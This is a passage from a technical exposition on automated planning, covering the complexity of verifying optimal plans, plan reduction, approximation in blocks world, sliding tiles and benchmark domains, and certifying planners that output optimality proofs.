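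Suppose the robot returns the slow route. A computer can quickly check that the route works, but its 501 actions are the minimum if and only if no assignment satisfies the formula. A fast general method for verifying that plans are optimal would therefore also give a fast way to prove that formulas have no satisfying assignment.

### Refuting and confirming

A single shorter plan is enough to refute a claim of optimality. The supervisor can validate the shorter plan in fewer than n steps, regardless of how it was found.

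Nobody knows of a comparable short proof for true claims in general. If every optimal plan had a short proof of its optimality that a computer could check in polynomial time, optimality verification would be in NP. Because the problem is coNP-complete, every other problem in coNP would be in NP too, and NP would equal coNP, which few complexity theorists expect.

Particular tasks can still have short proofs, such as the count of pickups, drops and moves in the parcel task. But the theorem makes it unlikely that any single kind of proof stays short for every optimal plan. A planner that outputs a proof along with its plan will therefore probably produce very long proofs for some tasks.

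Without a clever argument, the supervisor has to rule out the shorter plans one by one. If four actions are applicable at each step, the number of sequences with at most 11 actions is

1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4¹¹ = (4¹² − 1) / 3 = 5,592,405.

Validating the 12-action plan takes 12 steps. Checking every shorter sequence at one per second would take about 65 days. For a 24-action plan, the same check would take almost three million years.

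These figures overstate the work for a good search program, because many sequences lead to the same state and the program needs to continue from that state only once. In the two-parcel task, the robot can execute 270 sequences of at most five actions, but the task has only 48 states. A supervisor could confirm that the 6-action plan is the shortest by checking that none of the 270 sequences delivers both parcels. With ten parcels, there are too many sequences and too many states to check by hand.

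Trying some of the shorter sequences and finding no plan is weak evidence that the 12-action plan is the shortest. Even if the supervisor has tried five million of the 5,592,405, a shorter plan may be among the rest. It is better to try them in order of length, shortest first. After ruling out every sequence of at most eight actions, the supervisor has a lower bound of 9 and knows that the 12-action plan is at most three actions too long.

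### Nearly optimal plans and bare lengths

The supervisor might be satisfied with a plan that is within k steps of optimal. Lin and colleagues asked whether this is easier to verify than exact optimality, and in the worst case it is not. A plan of n actions is at most k steps too long exactly when no valid plan has n − k − 1 actions or fewer. Checking this is again the complement of bounded plan existence with a unary bound, so the problem is still coNP-complete.

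The tolerance can save a lot of work on a given task. With four applicable actions at each step, there are 87,381 sequences of at most eight actions, about 1/64 as many as there are of at most 11. But the work still grows fourfold with each additional action in the plan.

Allowing the plan to exceed the shortest length by a percentage instead of a fixed number of steps doesn't make checking easier either. Suppose the slow route has 1,001 actions and the supervisor only wants to know whether it is at most twice as long as necessary. If the formula can be satisfied, there is a plan of at most 500 actions, so the slow route is too long. If not, the slow route is optimal. The same argument works for a factor of 100 if the slow route has 50,001 actions.

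In practice, people can narrow the gap between a plan's length and the lower bound from both sides. *A Survey on Plan Optimization* (Bercher, Haslum and Muise, 2024) suggests combining methods that gradually improve a plan with methods that gradually raise the lower bound. If the supervisor's program proves that at least 9 actions are necessary and another program shortens the plan from 12 actions to 10, the plan is at most one action longer than the shortest possible.

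The problem is harder if the robot states only how long its plan is. For example, it might report that the shortest plan for a task has 1,048,575 actions, as in the 20-bit counter. The number takes only 20 binary digits, but a shorter plan that refutes the claim could have a million actions. Lin and colleagues show that this version is the complement of bounded plan existence with a binary bound, which makes it PSPACE-complete. They suggest using it to check task descriptions. An engineer who knows roughly how long a solution should be, but doesn't want to write it out, may ask whether the description allows a much shorter one.

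Their results for classical planning are as follows.

| Question | Grounded task | Lifted task |
|---|---|---|
| Plan validation | in P | in P |
| Bounded plan existence, bound in binary | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Bounded plan existence, bound in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Optimality verification | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Within k steps of optimal, plan given | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
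| Within k steps of optimal, only its length given | PSPACE-complete | coNEXPTIME-complete |

coNEXPTIME contains the problems whose "no" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time.

A lifted description makes finding a plan much harder, but it makes verification no harder in these terms when the robot supplies the whole plan. A shorter plan is still a list of fewer than n actions, each written as a schema's name and a few objects, so it is a short refutation of the robot's claim whether or not the description is lifted.

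In hierarchical planning, a plan must also follow from given recipes for breaking large tasks into smaller ones. Even checking that a plan is valid is NP-complete for grounded tasks. For lifted tasks, *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence* (Lauer, Lin and Bercher, 2025) proves that this check is EXPTIME-complete, so every general method needs exponential time in the worst case.

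### An expensive shortcut

Lin and colleagues measure a plan by its number of actions. A short derivation shows that verification can become harder when actions have different costs.

Take any task with N facts in which every action costs 1. If the task has a plan, it has one that costs at most 2ᴺ − 1, because a shortest plan never repeats a state. Suppose we add an action, called the shortcut, that has no preconditions, makes all the goal facts true, deletes nothing and costs 2ᴺ.

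The robot hands over a plan that consists of the shortcut alone. This plan is valid, and whether it is optimal depends on the original task:

- If the original task has a plan, that plan costs at most 2ᴺ − 1, so the shortcut is not optimal.
- If the original task has no plan, every valid plan for the new task must use the shortcut and costs at least 2ᴺ, so the shortcut is optimal.

To verify that this one-action plan is optimal, the supervisor has to determine that the original task has no plan. Plan existence is PSPACE-complete, and so is its complement, because a program with limited memory can reverse its final answer. Optimality verification is therefore PSPACE-hard when costs are written in binary. It is also in PSPACE, since the question is whether any plan costs less than the given one.

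The same construction works if the original actions have different whole-number costs. Helmert and Röger show that a solvable task of this kind has a plan costing at most c · (2ᴺ − 1), where c is the highest cost of any action, so the shortcut has to cost c · (2ᴺ − 1) + 1.

The shortcut's cost is enormous but easy to write down. For the ten-parcel task, it would be 2⁴³, or about 8.8 trillion. A slow route of actions costing 1 each would have the same effect, but the robot would have to write out every action. The supervisor's task would then be in coNP again, but only because the plan would be so long.

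Even refuting a false claim that a plan is optimal can be impractical. Suppose we add a shortcut of cost 2⁶⁰ to the 60-bit counter. The one-action plan is too expensive by 1, and the only cheaper plan has more than 10¹⁸ actions. A person can still calculate that plan's cost because the counter follows a regular pattern, but many tasks have no such visible pattern. *Is This a Good Decision?* (Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of expensive action to prove that checking whether a single action is optimal is also PSPACE-complete.

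The shortcut doesn't need a large cost if other actions can be free. When all the original actions are free and the shortcut costs 1, the one-action plan is again optimal exactly when the original task has no plan. For example, suppose a robot's only cost is calling a person for help, and one call always gets the job done. The claim that calling is the lowest-cost option is then true exactly when the robot can't reach the goal on its own.

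The coNP result also holds when action costs are positive whole numbers, as long as the plan's total cost is not much larger than the length of the task description. If a plan has a total cost of 40, any lower-cost plan has at most 39 actions, so it is a short refutation of the claim that the first plan is optimal. A supervisor who wants checkable claims therefore has some reason to prefer task descriptions with small positive costs.

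Bercher and colleagues describe verifying that a plan is optimal, in general, as proving that the task is unsolvable under a cost limit just below the plan's cost. They add that planning researchers have only fairly recently become interested in proving unsolvability efficiently. Researchers concentrated for decades on finding plans, and a program that is good at finding plans may be of little use when none exist.

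### Redundant actions

The supervisor can also do a much more modest check by looking for actions the robot could leave out. If the remaining actions still form a valid plan and the omitted ones have a positive total cost, the original plan was not optimal.

A program can quickly check whether any single action can be removed from a plan. It deletes each of the n actions in turn and validates the rest. The same method works for pairs of consecutive actions. *ACPBench* (2024), a benchmark of planning questions for language models, includes these two cases because a program can compute the correct answers in polynomial time.

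Testing actions one at a time is often not enough to find redundant ones. Suppose the robot picks up parcel 1, drops it again in A, and then carries out the 6-action plan. It can't drop the parcel without the first pickup, and it can't pick the parcel up again without the drop. Removing any one of the eight actions therefore breaks the plan, but the robot can omit the first two together. *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications* (Fink and Yang, 1993) gives a similar example in which someone fills a cup, empties it, fills it again and puts it in a microwave.

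In general, the unnecessary actions can be scattered throughout the plan, and a 50-action plan has about 10¹⁵ sets of actions to consider. Fink and Yang call a plan perfectly justified if the robot can't leave out any set of its actions and still reach the goal. They showed that reducing a plan to a perfectly justified one is NP-hard. Deciding whether any set of actions can be removed is NP-complete, so confirming that none can is coNP-complete. The supervisor therefore faces the same difficulty as with optimality. One working reduction proves that some actions can be removed, but in general there is no short proof that none can.

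Finding the shortest reduction can be hard even when finding a perfectly justified one is easy. In the building where each switch lights at most three corridors, pressing every switch is a valid plan. The supervisor can quickly cross out switches one at a time until every remaining switch is necessary. But finding the shortest reduction means finding the smallest set of switches that lights the building, which is NP-hard. *Action Elimination and Plan Neighborhood Graph Search* (Nakhost and Müller, 2010) proves hardness in much the same way. The proof starts from a task without deletions and builds a long plan that contains every short plan as a subsequence.

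Fink and Yang proposed a good approximate check, which Nakhost and Müller later rediscovered. The program removes one action and then every later action whose preconditions no longer hold. If the remaining plan still reaches the goal, the program keeps it. Otherwise, it restores the removed actions. It does this for each action in turn, in time that grows with the square of the plan's length. In the example with the extra pickup, removing the first pickup makes the first drop impossible, so the program removes both, which leaves the 6-action plan.

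Nakhost and Müller also constructed a plan in which the check misses unnecessary actions. In a version with doors, two doors are locked, and the robot has to hand over a parcel and leave both doors locked. It takes the key out of door 1, which unlocks that door. It presses a switch that locks door 1 and unlocks door 2. Then it hands over the parcel and locks door 2 with the key. Only the handover is necessary. But if the program removes the step of taking the key, the switch still unlocks door 2 and the robot can't lock it again, so the program restores the plan. Removing any of the other actions also fails, so all four remain.

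Such plans seem to be uncommon in practice. In an experiment reported by Bercher and colleagues, a version of this check that takes costs into account achieved over 80 percent of the greatest possible saving for all but one combination of planner and type of task. The saving can be large, because fast planners often produce wasteful plans. Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp (2025) found in *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* that half the actions were redundant in one planner's plans for a data-network domain, and 55 percent in another planner's plans for a hiking domain.

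Salerno and colleagues find the lowest-cost reduction of a plan by turning the problem into a new planning task. In this task, the planner goes through the original plan from beginning to end and either applies each action or skips it at zero cost. An optimal plan for the new task is a lowest-cost reduction of the original plan. For a plan with n actions, the planner still has up to 2ⁿ combinations to consider, but it doesn't have to choose among all the actions of the original task or put them in order.

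They also warn against removing obvious loops first. Say a robot has to turn on three lamps. It turns on lamps 1 and 2 with a shared switch, turns both off again, and then turns on lamps 1, 3 and 2 separately. The first two actions cancel out, and removing them leaves three actions, none of which is redundant. But the best reduction of the original plan has only two actions, turning on lamps 1 and 2 with the shared switch and then turning on lamp 3.

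Every optimal plan is perfectly justified if all actions have a positive cost, but a perfectly justified plan can be far from optimal. The 10-action parcel plan has no redundant actions, yet it is four actions too long. Reordering the same ten actions makes four of them redundant. The robot could pick up both parcels, carry them to C, drop them, walk back to A and return to C. Removing the last four actions leaves the optimal 6-action plan. Bercher and colleagues give a similar example with blocks, in which one order of six actions has no redundancy and another contains a pair that the robot can omit.

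The check is harder if the robot hands over a plan that leaves the order partly open and specifies only which actions must come before which others. The main result of *Eliminating Redundant Actions in Partially Ordered Plans* (Olz and Bercher, 2019), as Bercher and colleagues summarise it, is that testing whether even one given action can be removed from such a plan is NP-complete. After deleting the action, the checker may have to add new ordering constraints so that every order still allowed is a valid plan, and there can be many ways to do so.

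Sometimes the supervisor has good reason to accept only reductions of the existing plan, which remove actions and keep the rest in order. *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* (Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya, 2026) mentions space operations, where operators may prefer to skip some tasks rather than upload an unverified command sequence. The paper studies which goals to give up when a plan exceeds its budget and each goal has a value. Deciding whether a reduction can achieve a given total value within the budget is NP-complete, even if no action depends on any other. If the parcel robot's battery lasts for eight actions and the supervisor has approved only the 10-action plan, the best reduction delivers one parcel, although a new plan could deliver both in six actions.

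## Blocks, sliding tiles and delivery tasks: near-optimal plans

A robot that can't find a shortest plan in reasonable time may still find one that is provably not much longer. How close it can get depends on the kind of task. Researchers have worked this out in detail for the blocks world, a toy domain used as a planning example since the 1960s.

### Rebuilding towers of blocks

Equal-sized blocks stand in towers on a table with room for all of them. A robot moves one block at a time to reach a different arrangement. It can only take a block with nothing on top, and it puts the block on the table or on another block with nothing on top.

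A block is in place if it and everything below it already match the goal. Otherwise it is misplaced, even if it stands on the correct block, because that block has to move.

A simple method puts every misplaced block on the table and then builds the goal towers from the bottom up. It moves each misplaced block at most twice, and any plan must move each one at least once, so the method's plan is at most twice as long as the shortest plan.

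The ratio can come close to 2. Suppose the robot has to turn a tower of ten blocks upside down. The simple method takes nine moves to spread the blocks over the table and nine to rebuild the tower, 18 in all. The shortest plan takes ten, because the robot can put the top block on the table and then stack each of the others directly on the new tower.

Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, analysed a better method that finds this plan. It moves a block straight to its final position whenever it can, and otherwise sets a block aside on the table. It finds an optimal plan for many tasks, including Sussman's anomaly, which was famously difficult for early planners. In this task, C stands on A, B stands alone, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A planner that achieves either half of the goal first without regard to the other has to undo its work. Gupta and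 Nau's method moves C to the table, B onto C and A onto B, which is optimal.

The method can only produce a longer plan than necessary when there is a deadlock. In the smallest example, A is on C and B is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and B on C. Only A and B are misplaced, so the lower bound is two moves. But each is on the block where the other has to go, so the robot has to set one aside first. The shortest plan therefore has three moves: A to the table, B onto C, A onto D. The simple method would set both aside and take four.

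*Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) describes a heuristic whose initial version misjudged this small arrangement. The heuristic counts picking up and putting down as separate actions, so the shortest plan here has six. The initial version estimated four at the start, because its deadlock test missed this deadlock, and five after the arm had lifted either block. Both possible first steps therefore seemed to lead away from the goal. The final version works out which misplaced blocks have to wait for which others, and its estimate falls after the first step.

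In general, a deadlock is a ring of misplaced blocks in which each has to go somewhere that the next one obstructs. A single misplaced block also forms a deadlock if it stands above a block that it must also stand above in the goal. The robot then has to take it off the tower, rearrange the blocks underneath and put it back.

The length of an optimal plan is the number of misplaced blocks plus the smallest number of blocks that the robot must set aside to break every deadlock. Choosing those blocks can be difficult, because setting aside the block in the most deadlocks can make the plan longer than necessary. In one of Gupta and Nau's examples, 12 blocks are misplaced and there are six deadlocks. Block J belongs to three of them, while A, D and G belong to two each. A, D and G each form a deadlock on their own, so the robot has to set all three aside. This also breaks the deadlocks that involve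 J, so the optimal plan has 15 moves. Every plan that sets J aside has at least 16.

A supervisor can verify that the 15-move plan is optimal without considering any other plan, because twelve blocks must move and three deadlocks with no blocks in common each force one extra move. This argument is weaker when deadlocks share blocks. If the deadlocks were {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}, the robot would have to set two blocks aside, but the argument would prove only one extra move because each pair of deadlocks shares a block.

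Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Blocks World Revisited* (2001), treat the choice of which blocks to set aside as a hitting-set problem, where the aim is to find the smallest set that contains at least one member of each of several given sets. Gupta and Nau proved that the choice is NP-hard by translating another problem into it. In that problem, points are joined by arrows, and the aim is to delete as few arrows as possible so that no ring of arrows remains. In the simplest case, each tower is a point, and a misplaced block is an arrow from its current tower to the tower it has to join. Setting the block aside deletes its arrow. Before the proof, Gupta and Nau had asked several prominent planning researchers how hard it was to find shortest plans when the goal specifies every block's position. Some thought it was obviously easy, and others thought it was obviously hard.

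Near-optimal plans are easy to produce even for huge tasks. In *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, Slaney and Thiébaux (1996) tested programs that could handle ten thousand blocks in a second, with plans averaging well under twice the optimal length. *Planning by Rewriting* (2001) cites their measurements for the simple method as about 1.22 times the optimum at the sizes it examined. Their optimal solver handles up to about 150 blocks, according to their page *Blocks World*.

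### Sliding tiles

The 15-puzzle has fifteen numbered tiles and one gap on a 4 × 4 board. Each move slides a neighbouring tile into the gap. An n × n board has n² − 1 tiles, and people can solve any solvable board by filling it in row by row. Daniel Ratner and Manfred Warmuth proved in 1986 that finding a shortest solution is NP-hard when n can grow.

The sum of the tiles' distances from their places is an easily computed lower bound on the number of moves, because each move brings at most one tile one square closer to its place. This bound can be too low for much the same reason as a count of misplaced blocks. If tiles 1 and 2 occupy each other's places in the top row, their distances add up to 2, but they can't pass each other within the row. One of them has to leave the row and come back, which takes two more moves.

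On a thoroughly mixed board, a tile is on average about 2n/3 squares from its place, and the distances add up to about 2n³/3. Moving a tile into place takes at most a fixed multiple of n moves, so the row-by-row method needs at most a fixed multiple of n³ moves and stays within a constant factor of the optimum on such boards. This reasoning fails for a nearly ordered board, where the distances add up to much less. Ratner and Warmuth gave a polynomial-time method that stays within a fixed constant factor of the optimum on every board of every size.

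They also showed that finding a plan within a fixed number of moves of the optimum is NP-hard. In the blocks world, such an additive guarantee is much harder to give than a constant-factor guarantee because we can combine copies of a task. Suppose a fast method never wasted more than five moves. We could put six copies of the same task on one table and have the method solve them together. If the plan put a block from one copy onto a block from another, we could put it on the table instead. At least one copy would have no wasted moves, so the shortest of the six solutions would be optimal. This argument fails for a factor of 2, because a plan twice as long as necessary can be twice as long in every copy.

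This argument doesn't carry over directly to tile puzzles, because copies of a puzzle on a single board would share one empty square and interfere with each other.

### Competition benchmarks

Since 1998, the organisers of the International Planning Competition have published sets of test tasks, grouped into domains. All tasks in a domain have the same kinds of action but different objects, starting states and goals. Hoffmann, Edelkamp and colleagues (2006), in *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning*, count five variants of transportation among the seven domains of the first competition. Helmert, Mattmüller and Röger, in *Approximation Properties of Planning Benchmarks* (2006), classified the domains of the first four competitions by how close to the optimum a fast method can get. The classes are as follows:

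- PO: some polynomial-time method always finds an optimal plan.
- PTAS: for every factor above 1, however close to 1, some polynomial-time method guarantees it.
- APX: some polynomial-time method guarantees a fixed factor.
- poly-APX: some polynomial-time method guarantees a factor that grows at most polynomially with the size of the task.
- NPO: a computer that could guess correctly would find an optimal plan in polynomial time. For planning domains, this means that every solvable task has an optimal plan of at most polynomial length.

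Every domain in PO is also in PTAS, every domain in PTAS is in APX, and every domain in APX is in poly-APX. The proofs below come from Helmert's *Solving Planning Tasks in Theory and Practice* (2006).

| Domain | Class | What makes it easy or hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper | PO | There are only two rooms, and all balls have the same destination |
| Logistics | APX but not PTAS | The order of visits matters |
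| Rovers | poly-APX but not APX | One long drive can serve many goals |
| Mystery | NPO but not poly-APX | Limited fuel makes it hard to find any plan |
| Airport | outside NPO | Some shortest plans are exponentially long |

The "but not" entries assume that P ≠ NP. The Airport entry needs no assumption.

In Gripper, a robot with two hands has to carry balls from one room to another, at most two at a time. With 16 balls, it needs 16 pickups, 16 drops, eight trips over and seven trips back, for a total of 47 actions. The same count proves that no plan is shorter.

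Membership in PO doesn't guarantee that optimal plans are practical to find. For Schedule, a domain about machining and painting parts, Helmert proves membership with a method whose running time grows roughly as the number of parts to the power 614,400.

Logistics has trucks that drive within cities and aeroplanes that fly between them, and each vehicle can carry any number of parcels. Every place a vehicle can reach is one move away. Delivering the parcels one at a time takes at most twice the optimal number of actions. A parcel that travels from an office in one city to an office in another needs three loads and three unloads, one of each for the first truck, the plane and the second truck. The method makes at most one move before each load or unload. No plan can use fewer loads and unloads, so the moves at most double the total. In the earlier parcel example the factor was 3 because the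 robot had to make two moves to get from A to C or back.

Finding an optimal plan is hard even with one truck in one city, for a reason similar to the deadlocks in the blocks world. If one parcel has to go from X to Y and another from Y to X, a truck that starts elsewhere must visit X or Y twice. An optimal plan loads and unloads every parcel once, visits each place involved, and revisits the fewest places needed to break every cycle of deliveries. Choosing those places is again NP-hard.

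For this single truck, Helmert improves the factor from 2 to 7/6. The planner picks any place where at least three deliveries start or end, marks it for two visits and removes its deliveries from the list. It repeats this until only chains and separate rings of deliveries remain, then marks one place in each ring. With 30 parcels, the planner can pick at most ten places in the first stage, because each pick removes at least three deliveries. Even if all ten second visits are unnecessary, the optimal plan has at least 60 loads and unloads, so the excess is at most a sixth. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can bring the factor arbitrarily close to 1. The same limit applies to the blocks world, where the guaranteed factor is 2.

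In Rovers, several vehicles collect soil samples, analyse rocks and take pictures on another planet, and each can use only some of the routes. Suppose there are 100 samples to collect, and two of the rovers can each drive 1,000 steps to an area where 50 of the samples lie one step apart. A hundred other rovers can each drive 1,000 steps to a single sample. Sending the first two rovers takes about 2,100 moves. A method that handles one sample at a time and picks any suitable rover might send the other hundred instead, which takes about 100,000 moves.

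A better rule would avoid this mistake, but choosing the smallest group of rovers that can reach every sample is the minimum set cover problem, for which no polynomial-time method guarantees a fixed factor unless P = NP. Helmert found that, across the benchmarks, achieving one goal at a time usually guarantees a fixed factor where one is possible. Where a fast method can find plans but can't guarantee a fixed factor, it is usually because one action can help with several goals at once.

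Mystery is another delivery domain, whose description disguises places as "foods", vehicles as "pleasures" and cargo as "pains". Each place has a limited supply of fuel, and every departure uses some of it. Helmert suggests that fuel makes planning harder because it limits the number of moves, so finding any plan becomes much like finding a short one. Deciding whether a plan exists is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time planner can guarantee plans within a constant factor of the optimal length unless P = NP.

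In the Airport domain, aircraft move along taxiways, and each can block the segments around it. Some of the competition tasks closely follow real data from Munich Airport. Helmert shows that layouts can be designed to force the aircraft to move back and forth for an exponential number of steps, so no method can write out a plan for these layouts in polynomial time.

### Tasks without any guarantee

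Unless P = PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm for general STRIPS tasks can guarantee a plan within any factor of optimal, however large. Such an algorithm would have to return a plan whenever one exists and report failure otherwise, so it would decide plan existence, which is PSPACE-complete.

The binary counter described earlier shows that some plans are too long to write out in polynomial time. Estimating only the optimal cost, even to within a factor of a million, is no easier, because the method would still have to tell tasks with a plan from tasks without one. Adding a high-cost shortcut to every task guarantees a valid plan but doesn't make estimation easier, because if the shortcut's cost is high enough, a good estimate shows whether the robot can avoid it.

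Approximation can also be impossible when it is easy to decide whether a plan exists, as Peter Jonsson showed in 1999 for some restricted classes of planning tasks. A small change to the building with light switches gives an example. If each switch lights at most three corridors, the robot can press one switch for each corridor that is still dark. This takes at most one press per corridor, and every plan needs at least one press for every three corridors, so the robot's plan is at most three times as long as the shortest. If a switch can light any number of corridors, the task becomes minimum set cover. Pressing every switch still works, so deciding whether a plan exists is trivial, but no polynomial-time method guarantees a plan within a fixed factor of the shortest unless P = NP.

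Assembly, a competition domain about building machines from parts, is more extreme. Some parts have to go into a component and come out again before it is complete. In Helmert's corrected version of the domain, every task has a plan, but he constructs a series of tasks in which the nth needs at least as many actions as the nth Fibonacci number, while its description grows only polynomially. The hundredth task needs more than 3 × 10²⁰ actions.

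### The gap on a single task

For a single task, a planner can usually improve on the guarantee for the whole domain by comparing its plan with a lower bound.

Weighted A* is a common way to trade plan quality for speed. It continues from the state with the smallest g + W · h, where g is the cost so far, h is the heuristic estimate of the remaining cost and W is a number above 1 (plain A* uses W = 1). Because h counts for more, the search tends to keep moving towards the goal instead of returning to states it reached earlier. Bonet and Geffner (2001), in *Heuristic Search Planner 2.0*, report that their planner finds solutions faster with W = 2 than with smaller weights, though the solutions may cost up to twice the optimum.

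If h is admissible, the guarantee can be proved as follows. Let C* be the optimal cost. Until the search ends, its list of waiting states contains a state on an optimal plan that the search has reached at the lowest possible cost. For that state, g + h is at most C*, so g + W · h is at most W · C*. The search always selects the waiting state with the smallest g + W · h. When it selects a goal state, where h is 0, the cost of the plan is therefore at most W · C*.

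In the parcel example, with the earlier counting heuristic and W = 2, the total starts at 12. Suppose the search first tries taking one parcel to C and dropping it there. The total falls to 8, but it rises to 11 when the robot turns back. The state in which the robot holds both parcels in A has a total of 10, so the search continues from there. The total then falls with every action until the robot has delivered both parcels. The search returns the 6-action plan, although W = 2 guaranteed only a plan of at most 12 actions.

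Once the search has finished, the planner can compute a tighter bound. Any better plan it might have missed passes through one of the waiting states, so the smallest unweighted g + h among those states is a lower bound on the cost of all such plans. In the parcel search this bound is 6, so the planner can report that its 6-action plan is optimal, even though weighted A* doesn't generally find optimal plans.

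A lower bound is just as useful for judging a plan from another source. If the robot's plan is to carry the parcels one at a time, it takes 10 actions. The count of pickups, drops and moves gives a lower bound of 6, so the plan is at most four actions longer than an optimal plan, and at most 10/6, or about 1.67, times as long.

The true ratio may be smaller, because the bound may be too low. If the robot has only one hand, the 10-action plan is optimal. The same count still gives a valid bound of only 6, because it leaves out the trip back to A, so the planner would again report 1.67. A supervisor who sees only the ratio can't tell whether the robot should look for a better plan or a better bound.

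*Accuracy of Admissible Heuristic Functions in Selected Planning Domains* (Helmert and Mattmüller, 2008) compared several standard heuristics with the true costs in benchmark domains. Some usually gave estimates in proportion to the true cost. Others could fall short of it by arbitrarily large factors, which could make even an optimal plan look far from optimal.

Proving that a plan is optimal can take much more work than proving that it is within one action of optimal. Helmert and Röger (2007), in *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, considered a heuristic that underestimates the number of actions remaining by at most one. For the Gripper task with 16 balls, it would immediately give a lower bound of 46, so a planner with a 47-action plan could report that the plan is at most one action too long. To prove that the plan is optimal, A* would still have to process 5,046,269 states, about half of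 all the states in the task. Almost every state with an even number of balls in each room lies on some optimal plan, and A* can't rule any of them out if the heuristic is off by even one action.

The practical results match this. When Helmert and Röger wrote, neither of two leading optimal planners could solve more than 8 of the 20 standard Gripper tasks within reasonable limits, while planners that accept any valid plan solved all 20 in a few milliseconds. A person can prove the optimum for any number of balls by counting trips, but A* doesn't use the fact that the balls are interchangeable. Helmert and Röger favor exploiting such symmetries over refining heuristics further. They also note that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time heuristic can always estimate the remaining length of an optimal plan to within a fixed number of actions in any benchmark domain where optimal planning is NP-hard.

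For the robot's supervisor, a plan's length and a lower bound on the optimum can be more useful than the word "optimal". In the example of the 10-action plan and the battery that lasts for 8 actions, a lower bound of 6 makes it worth letting the planner continue, because a plan short enough for the battery might exist. If the lower bound is 9, the supervisor already knows that the task has to change, whether the optimum is 9 or 10. The two numbers are also informative when the planner runs out of time, whereas a plan can be called optimal only once they are equal.

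Simulating the plan confirms only its cost. When the lower bound comes from a search through millions of states, the supervisor has to trust the planner unless it also outputs a proof.

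## Planners that output a proof of optimality

A certifying algorithm returns each answer with a certificate, a machine-readable proof that the answer is correct. A separate, much simpler program can check the certificate. A certifying planner would give the robot's supervisor a plan and an optimality certificate, which proves that no plan costs less.

*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) divides the check between two programs. A plan validator such as VAL first simulates the plan and calculates its cost. A verifier then reads the original task, that cost and the certificate, and accepts only if the certificate proves that every valid plan costs at least as much. Neither check depends on how the planner found its answer.

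The alternative is to prove that the planner's code is correct for every input. *A∗ with hmax Definitely Finds Optimal Plans* (Behnke, Kilian and Gattinger, 2026) does this for a planner based on A*. But formally verified programs are usually much slower, and a change to the code can require a new proof. Programmers can make a certifying planner as fast and complicated as they like, because if it returns a wrong answer, a sound verifier will not accept a certificate for it.

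Such errors occur in mature software. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach*, a 2025 paper on optimisation solvers, reports nine cases, across four problems, in which certificates revealed that the commercial solver Gurobi had wrongly reported optimality. The main competition for SAT solvers has required certificates for unsatisfiable formulas since 2013. The planning competition has had a track for optimal planners since 2004, but its organisers have had to check results by other means, such as computing optimal costs in advance with a special program for each domain or proving lower bounds on paper.

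### A budget just below the plan's cost

*Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning* (Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson, 2023) presents two ways to certify that a plan is optimal. One builds on existing certificates for unsolvable tasks. It adds a cost limit to the task, set just below the plan's cost, so that the plan is optimal exactly when the new task is unsolvable.

For the 6-action parcel plan, the new task has six additional facts, from "0 actions used" to "5 actions used", and only "0 actions used" is true at the start. Five copies replace each of the sixteen actions, one for each number of actions used so far, from 0 to 4. The copy of "pick up parcel 1 in A" for the third step requires "2 actions used", deletes it and adds "3 actions used". Once "5 actions used" is true, the robot can do nothing more. The new task has 17 facts and 80 actions, and a planner that can certify unsolvability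 has to prove that this task has no plan.

This works for any task and any planner, as long as the optimal cost isn't too large. For the shortcut of cost 2⁴³ described earlier, the task would need 8.8 trillion budget facts. However, Mugdan and colleagues show with a very simple example that proving the new task unsolvable can take exponentially longer than finding the plan did.

Suppose n lights are off and each has its own switch, which works only while its light is off. The goal is to turn them all on. A* with the LM-cut heuristic solves this task after expanding (generating all successors of) n states. LM-cut ignores deletions and finds groups of actions from which every plan must use at least one. Here each switch is its own group, so the estimate always equals the number of lights still off.

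Now the planner gets the same task with a budget of n − 1 actions. The robot can reach every combination of lights except the one with all of them on, which makes 2ⁿ − 1 states. Because LM-cut ignores deletions, "0 actions used" stays true in its calculations, so the budget never seems to run out. LM-cut detects a dead end only in the n states where n − 1 lights are on and no action is possible. The planner has to expand all the others, which is 4 of the 7 states with three lights and 1,048,555 of the 1,048,575 with 20.

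A person sees immediately that turning on n lights takes n actions, because each switch turns on only one light. LM-cut's estimate for the original task amounted to this argument. The translation lost this argument because it replaced the question of how many actions are necessary with the question of which states are reachable.

A short argument still exists for the new task. In every reachable state, the number of lights that are on equals the number of actions used, so n lights can't be on after n − 1 actions. The planner doesn't find this argument because it examines states one at a time and never compares the two numbers. So a planner may expand a million states only because it uses an unsuitable kind of argument, not because the task is difficult to reason about.

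Another weakness of the method is that the certificate covers only the new task, so a bug in the program that adds the budget would go unnoticed.

### Lower bounds for sets of states

Mugdan and colleagues' other method keeps the original task and turns the planner's search into a proof. Each line of the proof gives a lower bound for a set of states, such as "from every state in S, reaching the goal costs at least 4". Some of the proof rules are obvious. Zero is a lower bound for every set, a bound for a set also holds for its subsets, and the smaller of two sets' bounds holds for their union.

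The main rule works backwards from the successors of a state. Take a state s that is not a goal state and has two successors:

- An action of cost 6 leads to s₁, from which the goal costs at least 2 more.
- An action of cost 4 leads to s₂, from which the goal costs at least 5 more.

A plan through s₁ costs at least 6 + 2 = 8, and a plan through s₂ costs at least 4 + 5 = 9. Every plan from s goes through one of them, so the lower bound for s is 8.

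The rule also works for a set S of states. S must contain no goal state, and every action taken in S must lead either to a state in S or to a set that already has a lower bound. Any plan that starts in S must eventually leave it. From that point, the plan costs at least as much as the action that leaves S plus the bound of the set it leads to. The smallest such total is therefore a lower bound for S.

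With the two parcels, we first apply the rule to the set of non-goal states, which shows that each is at least one action from the goal. The second application gives a bound of 2 to the states from which no single action reaches the goal, and so on. The sixth gives the initial state a bound of 6.

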